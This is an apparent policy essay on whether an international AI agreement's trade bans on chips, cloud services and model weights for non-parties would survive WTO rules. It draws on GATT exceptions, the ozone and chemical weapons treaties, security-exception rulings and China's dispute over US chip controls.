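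Suppose South Korea sold memory chips to parties to an AI agreement but refused to sell them to Brazil because Brazil had not joined. Brazil could argue that the refusal was an export ban and that South Korea had given other buyers an advantage.

The claim about equal treatment, under Article I, may be the weaker of the two. In *Export Controls Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade*, Jaffe (2026) found no ruling that had applied Article I to export controls imposed for security. Western governments have coordinated such controls since 1949, so the practice has long been presumed legitimate. When the United States, the European Union and Japan challenged China's limits on rare earth exports in 2012, they didn't invoke Article I, and they won mainly under Article XI. But Jaffe finds past interpretations of Article XI contradictory too, and thinks it a close call whether security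 controls breach either article.

A parallel agreement, the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS), covers cloud computing and access to hosted models. Its rule on equal treatment protects foreign services and the companies that supply them. MIRI's proposed ban on AI services from non-parties would discriminate against those companies. Refusing to sell cloud computing to a non-party is harder to challenge, because the agreement contains little about foreign customers. A non-party's cloud company with data centres in a member country would have a better claim than a foreign customer, since it is a supplier. WTO members have never settled whether a downloaded file, such as a set of model weights, is a good or a service.

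### The exception for health and resources

Article XX of the GATT excuses measures necessary to protect human, animal or plant life or health, and measures to conserve exhaustible natural resources if the country also limits its own production or consumption. Neither kind of measure may discriminate arbitrarily or unjustifiably between countries where the same conditions prevail, or be a disguised restriction on trade. The services agreement has a similar exception for health but none for natural resources.

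The OECD study of the Montreal Protocol lists five points that might help to defend the ozone bans, without predicting how a WTO panel would rule. An AI ban would share only some of them:

| In favour of the ozone bans | Would it apply to an AI ban? |
|---|---|
| The ozone layer is an exhaustible resource, and its loss harms health | Only the argument about health |
| Governments agreed that they needed to act | Not so far |
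| The treaty relied on international scientific, economic and technical assessments | Partly, since the International AI Safety Report reviews the evidence but sets no limits |
| Outsiders that complied were exempt, so membership alone did not decide who could trade | Under Belfield's plan and that of Trager and colleagues, but not under MIRI's draft |
| The bans were one part of a wider set of measures | Yes, if members also limited their own training |

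According to the study, nobody had brought a trade dispute over the ozone bans by 1997, even though many more countries were outside the Protocol in its early years. Nobody seems to have brought one since. According to the WTO guide, the Protocol's first four amendments also had universal membership by 2014, which left no non-party to complain. The next opportunity for a dispute comes in 2033, when the ban on trading HFCs with non-parties begins. Kazakhstan, Qatar and Ukraine are WTO members that have not ratified the Kigali Amendment, so they could bring a case if they are still outside it then. The lack of disputes shows that governments tolerated the bans, but no panel has ruled them lawful.

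An AI trade ban would have to pass a necessity test. Panels have refused to call a measure necessary when the country could reasonably have used one that restricted trade less. A non-party might offer to open its data centres to inspectors and argue that this made a ban on chips unnecessary. The agreement's members would then need to show that inspections alone were not enough, which could be true, given how hard it is to detect a stolen model.

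Whether a ban is lawful also depends on how members apply it. In 1998 the WTO's appeals court, the Appellate Body, ruled against an American ban on shrimp from countries that did not make fishing boats protect sea turtles, partly because the United States had negotiated seriously with some exporting countries and not with others. In 2001 the court accepted a revised version, after the United States had tried to negotiate with the rest and agreed to accept other equally effective ways of protecting turtles. An AI coalition that wrote its rules in private and then cut off everyone else would have the same problem.

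### The exception for security

Article XXI lets a member take "any action which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests" in three situations: when the action relates to nuclear materials, when it relates to trade in arms or in other goods that directly or indirectly supply a military, and when it is taken in time of "war or other emergency in international relations". *Security Exceptions* (Jean Monnet Program, 2025) describes a separate clause that covers actions a member takes to meet its obligations under the United Nations Charter for keeping international peace. The services agreement has a nearly identical exception.

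The Chemical Weapons Convention's trade bans would most naturally be justified under this article. Rautenbach and Kumar discuss how the treaty relates to WTO rules, but they stress the treaty's support for free trade in chemicals among members and name no WTO exception for the bans. The clause on military supplies fits the sale of a mustard gas ingredient to an army, but it fits less well when a textile factory wants the same chemical for dyeing. A party would then have to argue that it can't tell the two uses apart in a country without international inspections.

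The health exception is a possible fallback, but it has two weaknesses. First, parties accept end-use certificates for Schedule 3 chemicals, so a non-party could propose them as a milder alternative to the ban on Schedule 2 chemicals. Second, a non-party that follows all the treaty's rules gets no exemption. A 2004 UN Security Council resolution requires all states to control exports of materials for chemical weapons, but it does not require them to refuse trade with non-parties. Nobody appears to have tested any of these arguments, although two non-parties, Egypt and Israel, belong to the WTO and could have done so.

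Governments avoided ruling on the security exception for decades. In 1949 Czechoslovakia complained that the United States was denying it export licences for security reasons. The United States said it was restricting goods that would add to "military potential". Czechoslovakia replied that almost any goods could do that, and that the exception covered only supplies to actual armed forces. The GATT's members rejected the complaint by 17 votes to 1 without examining whether the controls broke Article I. AI chips raise the same question, since most of them go to commercial data centres but an army could use any of them.

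The first panel to interpret the article did so in 2019. Russia had stopped Ukrainian goods from crossing its territory to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan, and argued that no panel could review a decision about its own security. The United States largely agreed, but the panel rejected the argument and decided for itself whether there was an emergency in international relations, meaning something like armed conflict, serious tension or general instability. It then let Russia judge what its security required, provided that Russia acted in good faith and the measure had some plausible connection to the emergency. Russia won because its conflict with Ukraine was plainly an emergency.

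Later panels used much the same approach, with less welcome results for the countries that relied on the exception:

| Year | Measure | Ruling on the security exception |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Saudi Arabia did not prosecute a broadcaster that pirated a Qatari network's programmes | There was an emergency, but no plausible link between it and the failure to prosecute |
| 2022 | The United States put duties on steel and aluminium | No emergency in international relations |
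| 2022 | The United States required goods from Hong Kong to carry labels naming China as their origin | Relations were tense, but not gravely enough |

Under these rulings, an AI coalition could probably justify withholding chips from a country its members were close to war with. A ban on all non-parties would also affect countries they had no quarrel with. The members could argue that dangerous AI is the emergency, because a system trained anywhere could threaten everyone. No panel has considered this argument, and the rulings so far concern conflict between states rather than a dangerous technology. It would be much easier to make after a serious attack or accident.

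### China's complaint against the chip controls

In December 2022, two months after the chip controls began, China asked for consultations with the United States, the first step in a WTO dispute. It has expanded the complaint three times, most recently in January 2025. China relies on Articles I and XI of the GATT, and on rules about publishing regulations, investment, patents and services. Under the services rules, it claims that the United States unfairly administers its limits on what Americans may do for Chinese chipmakers. This claim does not rest on the rule of equal treatment.

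The United States agreed to consultations but said national security is a political matter that the WTO cannot review or resolve. It let Taiwan join them but refused Russia. Jaffe reports that the dispute had not gone to a panel when his article came out in spring 2026. In June, China's commerce ministry again accused the United States of abusing export controls, according to Xinhua's *China says U.S. abuse of export controls disrupts global semiconductor industrial, supply chains* (2026).

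China may have its own reasons to wait. It argued in the Russian case that panels could review security claims but should use "extreme caution", and a ruling that narrowed the security exception could also count against its controls on rare earths. Similarly, South Korea complained in 2019 about Japanese controls on three chipmaking materials but withdrew the case in 2023 without a ruling.

Two of China's arguments are useful to anyone designing an AI ban. First, it complains that the American control list covers about 2,800 items, while international arrangements, in which it includes the Chemical Weapons Convention, cover roughly 1,800. So China treats controls that many states have agreed on as more legitimate than those of one country. Second, it quotes an American law about keeping the country's "leadership" in science and manufacturing as evidence that the real motive is commercial.

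### Rulings that never become final

A country that loses before a panel can appeal. But the Appellate Body has been unable to hear appeals since December 2019, because the United States blocks the appointment of judges, so an appeal leaves the dispute unresolved. On 24 November 2026 Colombia, speaking for 132 members, made the 102nd proposal to fill the vacancies, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026). The United States refused again. It says the Appellate Body created obligations that members had never accepted, and counts 56 examples between 2000 and 2019.

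South Centre's *IRA Panel Ruling and the Crisis of WTO Reform* (2026) describes a recent example, a panel's decision of 30 January that American tax credits favouring domestic products broke WTO rules. The panel rejected the defence that the credits protected public morals, another of Article XX's exceptions. The United States then appealed, as LexisNexis' *WTO establishes panel on India automotive incentives and receives US tax appeal* reports.

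The United States could do the same if it lost a case over AI chips. The Netherlands and Japan would be in a different position because the European Union, Japan and China have all joined an interim arrangement in which arbitrators hear appeals between its members. China could therefore get a final ruling against the Dutch controls on ASML's machines or Japan's controls on chipmaking equipment. If the losing side didn't comply, China could ask for permission to retaliate.

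An outsider that retaliates without permission may break the rules itself. Turkey put duties on American goods in response to American duties on steel and aluminium. It treated the American duties as "safeguards", temporary duties against a surge of imports, to which WTO rules allow a response. In 2023 a panel decided that they were security measures, so Turkey's defence failed. The panel was deciding which rules applied to the American duties, while the 2022 ruling against the same duties addressed whether security justified them. Trade Law Daily's *WTO Says Turkey's Retaliatory Duties on US Section 232 Measures Violate Global Trade Rules* (2023) nonetheless sees a conflict between the two rulings.

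The United States wants to end such reviews. In March 2026 it proposed that a panel should only note that a member had invoked the security exception, according to IELP Blog's *The Trump and Biden Administrations' Proposals on the WTO Security Exceptions* (2026). The Biden administration made a similar suggestion in December 2024, but stressed that the affected country could still claim a "rebalancing" of trade benefits even though the measure was lawful. The post leaves open whether the Trump administration still accepts that part. Agreement looks distant, as Trade β Blog's *WTO REFORM* (2026) judged the prospects of the reform talks poor in late October. The American rule would protect a chip ban from legal challenge, but it would also protect Chinese limits on rare earths if China called them a security measure.

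### Writing a ban that could be defended

A UN Security Council resolution requiring states to withhold chips from non-parties would best protect the ban from legal challenge, because the trade rules' exception for actions taken under the UN Charter would then apply. China, Russia, Britain, France and the United States can each veto such a resolution. This protection is therefore realistic only if China supports the agreement, in which case the country most likely to challenge the ban would already be a party.

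Members of an AI agreement could also ask the WTO for a waiver. The WTO granted one in 2003 for the Kimberley Process, a scheme against the trade in diamonds that finance rebel armies. Its participants refuse to trade rough diamonds with non-participants. The waiver covers Articles I, XI and XIII, the same three that a chip ban would break. The rules allow three quarters of the WTO's members to approve a waiver, but they normally decide by consensus, so a WTO member outside the AI agreement could delay it.

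Without either of these, much depends on the text of the agreement. An exemption for outsiders that accept the same limits and inspections would help most, because members could then say that they discriminate based on conduct. It would also protect them against Taiwan, a WTO member that could bring a case if a ban cut it off. The members' own limits on training should be as strict as those they demand of others. A short list of the most advanced chips is easier to defend than MIRI's list, which also restricts sales of the kinds of processors found in phones. The agreement should explain the danger each restriction addresses, and an independent scientific body should support that explanation. If officials praised the ban for keeping their companies ahead, an outsider would cite their statements as evidence against it.

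Disputes between parties to an AI agreement need a separate rule. MIRI's draft could prevent one party from buying chipmaking equipment from another, and the would-be buyer might bring a complaint to the WTO. The ozone treaties provide for negotiation, mediation and, if both sides agree, arbitration or the International Court of Justice. In 1996 a WTO committee recommended that parties to an environmental treaty try the treaty's own procedures first, though Mexico insisted that parties remain free to choose the WTO. An AI agreement could require its parties to use its own procedure, but it could not bind non-parties.

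A ban on goods designed with AI from a country outside the agreement would be the hardest to defend. WTO rules restrict discrimination between "like" products, and such goods can be physically identical to ones the ban would allow. The Montreal Protocol's parties considered restricting products made with CFCs but not containing them, but they never adopted a ban, so they never had to argue this point.
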